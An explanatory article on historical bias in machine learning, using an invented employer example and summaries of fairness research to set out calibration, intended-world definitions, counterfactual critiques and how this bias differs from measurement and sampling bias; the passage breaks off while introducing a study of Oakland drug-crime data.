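# Historical bias in machine learning: when accurate training data record a world at odds with an application's values

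## How a model learns from records of the past

Machine learning is a way of building a computer program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks use such programs to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and employers to sort job applications. The examples are records of what happened to people in the past, and much of that past was discriminatory. Even when every record is accurate, the world the records describe can conflict with the values an application is meant to serve. Researchers call this mismatch historical bias.

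Knowing what a program does with accurate records makes it easier to see how they could cause trouble. The explanation involves only a few ideas, most of which require only arithmetic.

### Records, features and labels

Machine learning produces a model, a mathematical rule that takes in facts about a case and returns an estimate. Developers build the model from records called training data. Each record has features, the facts that the model uses as input, and a label, the recorded outcome or judgement that the model learns to predict. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give the example of a lender. The features might be each person's income, occupation, debts and number of credit cards, and the label might be whether that person repaid an earlier loan. With 1,000 such records, the lender might train the model on 600, use 100 to choose between versions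 of it, and hold back 300 to check its predictions on cases not used to build it.

Many features and labels are proxies, recorded quantities that stand in for others. Lenders use a credit score because they can't look up a person's creditworthiness, and developers of risk tools for courts use arrests because nobody has a full list of who committed crimes. Some labels are much closer than others to the thing of interest. The introduction to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, contrasts arrests with whether a defendant turned up for trial, which a court can record directly.

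### An invented employer

Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B who have worked for it. The only feature is whether a person holds a certain educational certificate, and the label is whether the person did well in the job. Good schools long shut out members of B, so 60% of A and 30% of B hold the certificate. In both groups, 80% of holders and 40% of non-holders did well.

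| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the certificate | 600 | 300 |
| Holders who do well | 480 | 240 |
| Do not hold it | 400 | 700 |
| Non-holders who do well | 160 | 280 |
| All who do well | 640 (64%) | 520 (52%) |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have a given outcome. Here the base rates of doing well are 64% for A and 52% for B, and the whole 12-point difference comes from the difference in the share of each group that holds a certificate. Certificate holders from A and B are equally likely to do well.

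The example assumes that the records of who did well are free of managers' prejudice and that the employer knows how all 2,000 people turned out. Real decision-makers seldom have records this accurate and complete. For example, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to.

### What training does

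To train a model, developers choose a measure of error, and a computer adjusts the model to make that error as small as possible on the training data. A common measure adds up the squared differences between the model's score and the actual outcome (1 for doing well, 0 for not) over all the records.

The employer's model has only the certificate to go on, so it can give only two different scores. Take the 900 holders from both groups together, of whom 720 did well and 180 did not. If the model gives each of them the score *s*, the total squared error is

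720(1 − *s*)² + 180*s*²

The sum is 225 at *s* = 0.5, 153 at 0.7, 144 at 0.8, and 153 at 0.9. It is lowest at 0.8, which is the share of holders who did well. For the 1,100 non-holders, of whom 440 did well, the same sum is lowest at 0.4.

This holds generally. In *Classification*, a later chapter of the textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write the ideal score as *r*(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*), the probability of the outcome *Y* given that the features *X* take the values *x*. They compare it to a lookup table that lists how often the outcome occurred for every combination of features. With dozens of features, there are far too many combinations to fill in the table from the data, so most of the technical work in machine learning goes into approximating it.

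Training picks up a pattern because it helps to reduce error, whether or not the pattern is just. The sum above contains certificates and outcomes, but not the reason 600 people in A hold the certificate and only 300 in B. If members of B had never been shut out of anything and had merely found school dull, training would return the same 0.8 and 0.4. The textbook's *Introduction* contrasts two patterns that a model might learn. The link between smoking and cancer is knowledge that we want from the data, while the link between girls and pink is a stereotype that we may want to leave behind. A learning algorithm has no general way to tell them apart, because the difference lies in social norms and moral judgement, which are not in the data. Mitchell and colleagues add that models reproduce unfair patterns to the extent that the models are predictive.

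Language models, the programs behind chatbots, begin their training in much the same way. The features are the words of a text so far, and the label is the next word.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if the predicted chances match how often the outcome occurs, so that among people with a predicted chance of 70%, about 70% have the outcome. It is calibrated by group if this is true within each group. In symbols, P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = *g*) = *r* for every score *r* and every group *g*.

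The employer's model passes this test exactly. Of the people with a score of 80%, 480 of 600 in A and 240 of 300 in B did well. Of those with a score of 40%, 160 of 400 in A and 280 of 700 in B did well. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that when a score is calibrated for each group, group membership provides no additional information about the outcome once the score is known.

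Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, showed that ordinary training, with no fairness requirement added, tends to produce calibration by group. *Classification* gives a small demonstration with US census data from California, Texas and Florida. A standard model trained to predict income, without any fairness adjustment, produced scores that were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

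The model must, however, be able to detect group membership, directly or through other features, wherever membership affects the outcome. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a case where this condition was not met. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, did not take account of gender. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score.

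The employer's model avoids this problem only because, in the example, a certificate means the same thing in both groups. In a real case, this might not be true. If schools turned away able members of B, then B's non-holders should include a larger share of able people than A's, and perhaps more than 40% of them would do well. The example excludes this possibility so that a badly fitted model can't explain what follows.

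Calibration is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. It describes the whole group of people who share a score, so a score of 80% does not show whether a particular person will do well. A model can also be calibrated without using all the relevant facts. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. So long as majority and minority applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas. The employer's model is similarly crude. It gives 700 people in B a score of 40% and cannot separate the 280 who would do well from the 420 who would not.

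### From a score to a decision

To turn scores into decisions, the employer needs a decision threshold, a score above which it hires. The best threshold depends on the gain *g* from a good hire and the loss *l* from a bad one. Hiring someone whose chance of doing well is *p* brings a net gain on average when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the same reasoning to defendants awaiting trial: if the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a court should detain those whose chance of committing one is at least 50%.

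If the employer uses its model with a 50% cut-off on new applicants who resemble the people in its records, it hires every holder and no one else. That means hiring 60% of A and 30% of B, a much wider difference than the one between the base rates. Moving the cut-off anywhere between 40% and 80% changes nothing, because the model gives no scores in that range. For example, if a bad hire costs three times what a good one brings in, the cut-off rises to 75%, but the same people get the jobs. With a cut-off below 40%, the employer would hire everyone.

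The employer's error rates also differ between the groups. Of every 1,000 people from A, 640 would do well, and the employer passes over 160 of those, or 25%. Of every 1,000 from B, 520 would do well, and it passes over 280 of those, or 54%. When groups have different base rates, a calibrated score always produces some difference in error rates unless it predicts perfectly.

### Protected attributes

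The model never used anyone's group membership. Many employers would find that reassuring, since group membership may well be a protected attribute, a characteristic such as caste, sex or race on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Protected attributes vary from place to place, and in the United States they include race, sex, religion and disability.

But the data still contain information about group when the attribute is left out, because the certificate is a proxy for group as well as for skill. Guessing "A" for every certificate holder and "B" for everyone else would be right for 1,300 of the 2,000 people, or 65%, compared with 50% for coin-tossing. More features make the guesses better. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. One visit is weak evidence of gender, but a browsing history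 contains many clues of that strength, and together they can identify gender fairly accurately.

Deleting the proxies as well usually has a drawback, because many of them carry information that the employer has good reason to want. Without the certificate, this employer's model would have no information about applicants and would give everyone the same score of 58%.

### A correct result that the employer may not want

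Every record in the example is correct, and the employer left nobody out of the data. The model is calibrated for both groups, and the cut-off is the same for everyone. The employer may still not want to hire 60% of one group and 30% of the other. It may be a public body with a duty to open its jobs to group B, or a firm whose owners don't want their hiring to depend on schools' old admissions policies. More records of the same kind would not help, since they would show the same percentages.

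The invented example resembles a real case. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had completed high school, and Black pupils had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for all but its lowest-paid department, the only one in which it had employed Black workers before 1965. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the US Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful because the company had not shown that it was related to doing the job. White employees without diplomas, hired before the rule was introduced, were performing satisfactorily. The invented employer presents a harder case because its position is stronger than Duke Power's was. Its certificate does predict performance, by a wide margin.

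Being passed over for a job is an example of allocative harm. In a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo, Kate Crawford described this as a system allocating or withholding an opportunity or resource. She distinguished it from representational harm, the stereotyping or demeaning of a group whether or not anything is withheld from it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines representational harm by its effect of further entrenching a harmful social hierarchy. A translation program that turns a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun into "he" for one occupation and "she" for another can do representational harm without denying anyone a job.

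## What historical bias is: the real world and the intended world

The invented employer may still not want the hiring that follows from its correct records and calibrated model. The records alone don't explain why. We have to compare the world they describe with the intended world, the one that would exist if people had lived up to the values the application should serve. Researchers who define historical bias all make some comparison of this kind, but they disagree about the details, which affect what data count as biased.

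### From preexisting bias to historical bias

The idea of historical bias predates the term. Batya Friedman, a computer scientist, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, outlined a theory of bias in computer systems in 1993 and published it in full in 1996. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report, summarises the theory. It defines a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes isolated injustices and systematic errors with no unfair outcome.

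The theory sorts biases by origin. Technical bias comes from design problems, such as a computerised voting system with so many written directions that people with little schooling spoil their votes. Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, for example when pupils who grew up learning to cooperate have to use educational games that reward competition. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system.

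One case in the workshop report was an adventure game in which the player could be a male thief, a male magician or a male warrior. Prejudice got into products like this through the people who designed or commissioned them, sometimes without their knowing it. None of the report's cases involved a program that learned from records. With machine learning, prejudice can also come from the data, because a model can pick up a pattern even if nobody who worked on it shares the prejudice.

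In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) called this second route historical bias. They defined it as a misalignment between the world as it is and the values or objectives that developers want a model to encode. This is a normative concern, about how things ought to be, and perfect sampling does not remove it. The 2021 version of their paper instead defines historical bias by its results. Under that definition, it is present when the past or present state of the world leads to a model that does harm, however good the measurement and sampling.

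The 2019 definition is useful because people can apply it before a model exists. The employer can see that 60% of one group and 30% of the other hold a certificate, and that this conflicts with a duty to open its jobs to both. Under the 2021 wording, there is no historical bias until someone trains a model and the model does harm.

The 2019 definition is weak because the values could be anyone's. If a firm wanted to keep group B out, any records that showed B doing well would conflict with its values and, on the wording alone, count as historical bias. The 2021 definition avoids this by focusing on the people a model harms. But harm is a very broad category. An applicant whom a bank correctly turns down may be worse off even if discrimination played no part. Deciding which harms matter requires a set of values, so the 2021 definition depends on something like the 2019 one. Neither definition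 mentions past discrimination, although the term "historical bias" suggests it.

The later version makes clearer that the world "as it was" can cause trouble. Its example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from large collections of text to represent the meanings of words. Embeddings learned from a particular decade's text reflect that decade's biases about women and ethnic minorities. A developer who uses old text can therefore reproduce attitudes that many people have since given up.

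Suresh and Guttag also changed their minds about where historical bias arises. In 2019 they grouped it with measurement bias, as a problem with how developers turn the quantities of interest into recorded features and labels. But historical bias can't be a measurement problem if it persists even when measurement is perfect. In 2021 they placed it in the distribution of those quantities across the whole population, before anyone samples or measures anything.

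Mitchell and colleagues prefer the term societal bias, which they contrast with statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. Data with societal bias may be accurate and representative, but they record objectionable social structures, which would work against the decision-maker's goals if a policy reproduced them. Requiring the structures to be objectionable excludes the case of the firm that wants to keep group B out. But the reference to the decision-maker's goals creates a new difficulty, because a bank that cares only about profit might find nothing in its data that conflicts with its goals, however bad the history behind them.

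These definitions all concern the content of the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a wider misalignment between the accuracy and efficiency that developers usually aim for and the values that society expects their systems to uphold. A system could have this misalignment even if its data came from a perfectly just world.

### A definition that one can program

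Researchers who generate artificial data to study bias need a definition that they can write as an equation. One such definition says that historical bias is present when a quantity that matters for the task depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as sex, and in principle should not. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) has a version of this for loans. A person's salary *R* is

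*R* = −*βA* + *N*

where *A* is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and *N* is a random amount drawn in the same way for both. The coefficient *β* is the size of the historical bias. If it is 5,000, membership of the group lowers a person's salary by 5,000. Similar coefficients lower the quality of the part of the city where the person lives, or the underlying score that determines the outcome. All of this happens to people in the simulated world. Errors in observing them come in at a separate, later step.

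Setting every *β* to zero gives the intended world, but the judgment that every *β* should be zero comes from outside the equation. A pay gap between new and experienced staff would have the same form, and few people would call it bias.

The source of a dependence may not be visible in the numbers either. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that in an earlier framework for artificial data, historical bias and measurement bias in the label are mathematically equivalent. The framework gives each its own parameter only to show that they come from different sources. A researcher who sees that one group has fewer good outcomes therefore also needs to know something about how that figure arose.

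### One set of data, two uses

If historical bias is a mismatch between data and an application's values, it depends on both, so the same data can be biased for one use and not for another.

In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that number. Results that do would be informative for a journalist who wants to see who runs big companies, and a more balanced set would be misleading. But a teenager might type the same query to learn what a chief executive is, and then those results would present the job as a man's and might reinforce a stereotype.

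Suresh and Guttag would have a range of people, including those the results affect, weigh the possible harms, and they accept that the decision may go against the data even if the data are perfect. By the time they wrote, Google had changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. The accurate result is also in some doubt, since most chief executives run companies much smaller than those in the Fortune 500.

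Historical bias is harder to isolate in crime data because real crime data also contain so much measurement error. Suresh and Guttag argue that even a perfect count of every crime in a city could still reflect the historical factors that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods. Mitchell and colleagues agree that such data would be free of bias only in the statistical sense. They add that crime rates depend on how a society defines crime, so the count would cover only what legislators have chosen to prohibit.

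Whether this is a problem depends on what the city does with the count. If officials are deciding where to open services for victims, they need the actual numbers. Lowering the figures for poor neighbourhoods to what they would have been under a fairer history would leave residents there with less help. If a court uses the same count to score defendants by neighbourhood, it detains some of them partly because of how earlier governments treated the place where they live. A developer therefore can't certify a data set as free of historical bias without knowing what people will use it for.

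### Construct space, observed space and two worldviews

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) gives a mathematical framework for comparisons of this kind. It describes a decision in terms of three spaces, each a set of people or outcomes with a distance between any two of them. A small distance means that the two are similar.

The construct space contains the qualities on which the decision-maker would ideally base the decision, such as an applicant's knowledge of a job. Nobody can observe these directly. The observed space contains what people can record instead, such as years of experience. The decision space contains the outcomes, which might be "hire" and "reject" or a prediction of how productive each applicant would be. A model has access only to the observed space, so anyone who calls its decisions fair is assuming something about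 how the observations relate to the constructs, and nobody can check that assumption directly.

Friedler and colleagues identify two common assumptions, which they call worldviews. According to "what you see is what you get", the observed space is a nearly faithful copy of the construct space, so any two people are almost the same distance apart in both. In college admissions, some combination of grades and test scores would then correctly compare applicants' real abilities. According to "we're all equal", the groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space. A large difference between groups in test scores must then have arisen during observation.

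*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) defines two worldviews. Let *Y*′ be the true outcome, *Y* the recorded outcome and *Z* the group. In the first worldview, the recorded outcome is the true outcome (*Y*′ = *Y*). In the second, *Y*′ is independent of *Z*, so P(*Y*′ = 1 | *Z* = *z*) is the same for every group *z*. Both can be true only if *Y* is also independent of *Z*.

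If the "what you see is what you get" worldview is correct, a decision-maker who treats people with similar records similarly also treats people who are actually similar similarly. If the groups are equal, giving them similar outcomes avoids discriminating between them. But if the groups differ in the construct space, giving them equal outcomes disadvantages the one that performs better. Nobody observes that space, so nobody can tell from the data which worldview is correct. Friedler and colleagues note that people may adopt one as a strategy without believing it.

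In the invented employer's case, the records of who did well are correct by assumption, so what you see is what you get. The groups are not equal, since 64% of A and 52% of B do well. On a literal reading of the framework, then, nothing is wrong with the step from constructs to observations, because the exclusion of group B from good schools had its effect before that step.

### Ability now, or ability had life been fair

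Whether the framework can deal with historical bias depends on what the construct is. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but decision-makers should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from things outside people's control. In their admissions example, a college might select for ability at the time of admission, potential at birth, or the ability applicants would have had if their class backgrounds had been equal. The same applicant could rank high on one of these constructs and low on another.

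*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) makes the difference explicit by adding a fourth space, for innate potential. People start with some potential, which their lives turn into realised abilities to different degrees. Inequalities that arise between groups at this stage are "life's bias". Measurement comes afterwards and can introduce further errors. "We're all equal" can then mean equal in potential or equal in realised abilities. If members of the employer's groups A and B are born with equal potential, life's bias accounts for the whole gap in their realised abilities.

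Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same, but the readings differ considerably for the employer. Suppose it hires 600 of the 1,000 people in each group. If the groups had equal realised ability and only the records were wrong, this need not make its hires any worse. But realised ability does differ here, so the 600 from B would consist of 300 certificate holders, of whom 240 would do well, and 300 non-holders, of whom 120 would. In total, 60% of its hires from B would do well, compared with 80% of those from A.

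Which construct is appropriate depends on the decision. A hospital that needs a surgeon immediately must judge candidates by present skill, even if their opportunities to acquire it were unfair. A medical school has more reason to look for potential, because it will spend years training the people it admits. Friedler and colleagues report a related view from the economist John Roemer, who asks when in a person's life opportunities should be equalized. In his view, people are responsible for their own efforts and choices after that point.

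There is a good case for using "construct" to mean current ability and treating life's bias separately. The claim that the records are wrong needs different evidence from the claim that the world was unfair, and an ambiguous construct makes the two easy to confuse.

### The fictitious, normatively desired world

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, describe the intended world more directly. They start from Aristotle's principle that justice means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. No two people are equal in every respect, so somebody has to decide which respects count. For a decision that uses a model, this comes down to three normative questions:

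1. Which attributes, if any, are protected?
2. What makes two people equal for the purposes of the task? In a tax system it might be their income, and in a court their chance of reoffending.
3. How should treatment depend on that measure? Tax rates, for example, might rise in steps as income rises.

Bothmann and colleagues hold that people have to settle these questions outside machine learning. Who should settle them is a matter of dispute.

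If there are no protected attributes, a court that bases its decisions on the chance of reoffending uses each person's actual chance, *π*. But if ethnicity affects *π*, perhaps through schooling or place of residence, and society decides that individuals should not bear the consequences, the right measure is *ψ*, the chance the same person would have in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world. In that world, protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features.

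They illustrate this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, for the COMPAS data on reoffending. Its variables are ethnicity, age, gender, the number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. In the real world, ethnicity affects prior offences, the charge and reoffending. Deleting the arrows for those effects gives the fictitious world, where prior offences still affect a person's chance of reoffending but ethnicity no longer affects the number of prior offences. Age and gender keep their effects because only ethnicity is a protected attribute in this illustration. If a legislature also protected gender, a different diagram would be needed.

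The invented employer's diagram is simpler. Group affects who gets a certificate, and the certificate affects who does well. There is no direct arrow from group to doing well, because certificate holders in groups A and B do equally well. Deleting the arrow from group to certificate changes the figures for every 1,000 people in group B as follows.

| | Group B, real world | Group B, intended world |
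|---|---|---|
| Hold the certificate | 300 | 600 |
| Holders who do well | 240 | 480 |
| Do not hold it | 700 | 400 |
| Non-holders who do well | 280 | 160 |
| All who do well | 520 (52%) | 640 (64%) |

The intended world's figures for B are the same as A's. They depend on assumptions that the employer's records can't confirm, such as that studying for the certificate makes people better at the job. The records are also compatible with the certificate only identifying people who would have done well anyway. In that case, admitting another 300 members of B to good schools would produce more certificates, but the number who do well would stay at 520.

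Another assumption is that schools would have created extra places for B. If they had instead shared the existing 900 certificates equally, 45% of each group would hold one and 58% of each group would do well. This world fits the definition equally well, because group membership has no effect in it either. In their COMPAS illustration, Bothmann and colleagues adjust the records of non-white people towards those of white people and leave white people's features unchanged, which corresponds to the version with 60%.

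The employer also can't learn much about individuals from the totals. Of the 700 people in B without a certificate, 300 would have one in the intended world, but the employer doesn't know which 300. It can only give each of the 700 the average chance of doing well, 57% instead of 40%. With a cut-off of 50%, it would then hire everyone in B and only 60% of A. Bothmann and colleagues warn more generally that people with the same recorded features are not really the same, and that treating them as if they were can be unfair in any world. Nobody can collect better records from a fictitious world, so they propose an algorithm that transforms real data to approximate it.

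### Can one switch off race or caste?

Some philosophers doubt whether comparisons of this kind make sense when the attribute is a social category. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) direct this objection mainly at counterfactual fairness, a test that Matt Kusner and co-authors proposed in 2017. A decision passes this test if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. To apply the test to a law school applicant, a researcher changes the applicant's race in a causal model and checks whether the prediction changes.

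Kasirzadeh and Smart ask what the researcher has changed. The theory that race is a biological trait, which one could imagine replacing while leaving the rest of the person intact, is scientifically outdated. Social constructivists hold that historical events and political power created racial categories, and some of them define race partly by a group's place in a hierarchy. On that view, one can't change race separately from the rest of a person's life. An applicant who had never been Latina might have had a different family, neighbourhood and school, and it is hard to say in what sense she would be the same applicant. Caste, a hereditary ranking of groups found mainly in South Asia, raises the same difficulty, since it has long influenced whom people marry and what work they do.

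Kusner and co-authors reply that researchers can change something narrower, such as the race that a decision-maker perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed account of perceived race either. Their objection seems too strong for simple experiments, since a researcher can send employers identical applications under different names and compare the responses without a theory of race. But such an experiment measures only how employers react to a name, and not how exclusion from good schools affected applicants years earlier, which is what matters for historical bias.

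The work of Bothmann and colleagues suggests a better reply. In their fictitious world, people stay in their groups, but the effects of belonging to those groups change. The employer therefore has to estimate how many members of B would hold certificates if schools had admitted both groups on the same terms, rather than imagine a member of B as a member of A. Schools can change their admission rules, so the question has a reasonably clear meaning, and evidence can help to answer it. The reply is only partial, because someone who thinks that caste consists in unequal treatment will say that a world in which caste has no effects is a world without caste. Such a world may be acceptable as a goal, but it is very different from ours and harder to describe with a few arrows in a causal diagram.

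Kasirzadeh and Smart have another argument, which I find no full reply to in this literature.

A given fact is different in many possible worlds, and there is no neutral way to choose the one most similar to ours. The employer's two intended worlds, one where 60% of each group has certificates and one where 45% does, show how much can depend on the choice. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that developers state their choices openly, including which theory of race they assume and whom they consulted about it. Developers still have to choose, but others can then criticise their choices more easily.

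### An ideal world as a guide to action

Even if everyone agreed on the intended world, it might be a poor guide to what to do in this one. Fazelpour and Lipton argue this in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, drawing on a debate in political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and judge the actual one by how far it falls short, while non-ideal theorists start with particular injustices and look for their causes. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most work on fair machine learning is ideal theory on a small scale and has the same weaknesses.

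One weakness of an ideal is that it helps people notice only the injustices its creators had in mind. For example, if the ideal is equal treatment of groups, a judge can meet it by refusing parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case.

The size of a gap also doesn't show what caused it. In American higher education, the representation of both Asian and Black students differs from that of white students. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that the disparity that appears to favour Asian students emerged despite a history of discrimination, while the disparity for Black students stems from such a history. A measure based only on distance from parity would treat the two alike.

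Trying to close a gap directly can make matters worse. Some opponents of affirmative action argue that because an ideal society would ignore race, governments should end policies that consider it. This would block efforts to repair the effects of past racism. Fazelpour and Lipton also describe a study of computer science graduate admissions that tested a method for equalising outcomes for men and women without using gender directly. The method favoured applicants from subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, which put women in subfields with few women, such as machine learning, at a disadvantage.

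Ideal theorists often assume that nearly everyone does what justice requires, which leaves open who should act when schools have failed people, and what one employer owes them. The employer can't learn from the figure of 600 certificates for group B whether to hire people without certificates, pay for courses, or leave the problem to the government. Matching the intended world in one respect can also mean departing from it in another. If the employer hires 60% of each group, its hiring rates are those of the intended world, but only 60% of the people it hires from B do well, instead of 80%. Fazelpour and Lipton similarly interpret the well-known conflicts between statistical measures of fairness as showing that a decision-maker who starts from an unjust world can't match the ideal in every respect at once.

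Defenders of the intended world can partly answer these criticisms, which apply most clearly to measures that only compare groups. Bothmann and colleagues require a causal diagram, and therefore some account of how the gap arose. Fazelpour and Lipton reply that causal methods still lack a theory of how those causes affect the decision-maker's responsibilities. They are right about this, and the three normative questions do not provide one. But an employer can use an intended world to identify what is wrong with its data without acting as if that world already existed.

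Fazelpour and Lipton still leave a role for ideals. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they suggest treating an ideal as a hypothesis about how to solve a problem, which people should revise if it fails in practice. The employer could treat its figure of 64% this way. It might pay for 50 people, chosen at random from those in group B without the certificate, to study for it, then see how they do in the job. If about 40 did well, the figure would look sound. If only about 20 did, as one would expect without the course, the course probably teaches little that the job requires, and the employer would have to rework its intended world.

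## How historical bias differs from measurement error and unrepresentative samples

An employer needs to know whether its records describe the world accurately before it compares them with the world it wants. The hypothetical employer's records were assumed to be accurate and to cover everyone. Real records contain errors and leave people out, and either fault can make a model treat a group badly even if nothing in the world conflicts with the employer's values.

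To tell these problems apart, it helps to ask whether a given one would remain if developers could measure every quantity perfectly, and whether it would remain if they had records on everyone.

### The two tests

Representation bias is poor performance for a group caused by having too few examples of that group in the data. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures used to train image-recognition programs. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only 1% from China. A program trained on them did significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom when the picture came from an under-sampled country such as Pakistan. This could happen even if every label were correct, but adding enough pictures from Pakistan should fix the problem.

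Measurement bias arises when data measure the quantity of interest inaccurately, often with larger errors for one group than another. Suppose a company counts mistakes in two factories but watches the workers in one more closely. Those workers will look more careless even if they aren't. Collecting records on every worker in both factories wouldn't remove this false difference, but watching both factories equally would.

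Historical bias remains even when the measurements are accurate and the sample is representative. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, imagine perfectly collected data on how qualified men and women are for technology jobs. A model that learned from such data to predict that men are more skilled could still do harm.

| | With perfect measurement | With records on everyone |
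|---|---|---|
| Representation bias | Remains | Disappears |
| Measurement bias | Disappears | Remains |
| Historical bias | Remains | Remains |

A representative sample has to reflect everyone on whom the model will be used. Suresh and Guttag point out that data that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis. Even a perfectly random sample can contain too few members of a small group. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a medical model may work less well for them, and the remedy is to collect more data on them.

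One set of records can have all of these problems. Suppose the invented employer's managers are prejudiced and fail to credit a quarter of the people in group B who do well. Of 1,000 people in B, 520 do well but the records show only 390, or 39%, compared with a correct 64% for group A. The recorded gap is 25 percentage points, of which 13 come from the managers and 12 from the schools that shut out members of B. Now suppose the employer has records on only 20 people from B. The 39% could easily come out as 30% or 50% by chance. Hiring more people from B and recording their results would correct the chance error, and honest managers would remove the 13 points, but the 12 points from the schools would remain.

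### Why more data from the same source may not help

Suresh and Guttag explain the difference by describing the production of a model as a chain of functions. The chain begins with *X* and *Y*, the features and labels that developers would ideally know for a whole population of *N* people. A sampling function *s* picks out *n* of them. Two more functions, *r* and *t*, turn those people's true features and labels into recorded proxies, *X*′ and *Y*′. Training then produces a function *f* that predicts *Y*′ from *X*′, although the developers wanted one that predicts *Y* from *X*.

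(*X*, *Y*) for *N* people → *s* → (*X*, *Y*) for *n* people → *r*, *t* → (*X*′, *Y*′) → training → *f*

Collecting more data changes the sampling function *s*, so it can help when *s* picked too few people from some group. Measurement bias comes from the measurement functions *r* and *t*, and every new record passes through the same two functions. Historical bias is in the distribution of *X* and *Y* before sampling and measurement, so a larger faithful sample only reproduces it more precisely.

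Developers can also choose *s* so that the sample deliberately differs from the population, for example by including more successful members of a disadvantaged group than a random sample would. Suresh and Guttag think that this may combat historical bias, even though sampling did not cause it.

They illustrate the difference with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks, but it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the model was trained on too few examples, so she retrains it with records of more women who had heart attacks, and its performance for women improves. Her co-worker, who is hiring laboratory technicians, trains a model on CVs and on people's ratings of earlier candidates. The model is much less likely to predict that women are suitable. He also collects many more examples of women, but the gap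 between men and women remains.

The researcher's sample was unrepresentative, while her colleague's data contained measurement error. His model used raters' judgements as a proxy for candidates' true suitability, which allowed it to discriminate by gender. Although old prejudice shaped the ratings, this was not historical bias, because accurate ratings would fix the problem. It would be historical bias if the women really were less prepared on average, say because technical colleges had turned them away, and the ratings correctly recorded that.

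Small changes to the story would also change what kind of bias the first problem is. Hospital records show who was diagnosed with a heart attack, and Suresh and Guttag note that doctors misdiagnose or underdiagnose some groups more often than others. If the hospital's doctors had recorded many women's heart attacks as something else, more records from the same doctors would contain the same mistakes.

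### Injustice that causes errors and injustice that doesn't

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, makes a similar distinction from an ethical perspective. What she calls accuracy-affecting injustice makes data wrong, as when sexist managers underrate women or police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely. Nonaccuracy-affecting injustice leaves the data correct but produces the facts they record. If racial discrimination has kept many Black Americans in low-paid jobs, accurate earnings data reflect that discrimination. Similarly, if politicians underfund schools in poor neighbourhoods, accurate data on who is ready for university reflect that underfunding.

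Her first category includes unjust sampling as well as unjust measurement. She mentions facial recognition programs that work less well on Black faces because their developers trained them mostly on white ones. The category leaves out innocent mistakes, which are common. Her second category is slightly narrower than historical bias, because a mismatch between the world and an application's values need not come from injustice.

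The word "historical" can mislead, because past discrimination may produce errors in the records, real differences between people, or both. We therefore can't tell which problem a field's data have just from knowing that the field has a history of discrimination. Hellman observes that critics who call data biased usually have errors in mind. She expects unjust errors to become rarer as data collection improves, so accurate records of unjust differences would make up more of the problem. Her paper is mainly about whether such records give anyone a moral reason to act differently.

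### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined how far police data on drug crime in Oakland, California, differed from actual drug use. Nobody has a complete list of drug users, so they built an artificial population that matched the city's demographics and combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid covering the city.

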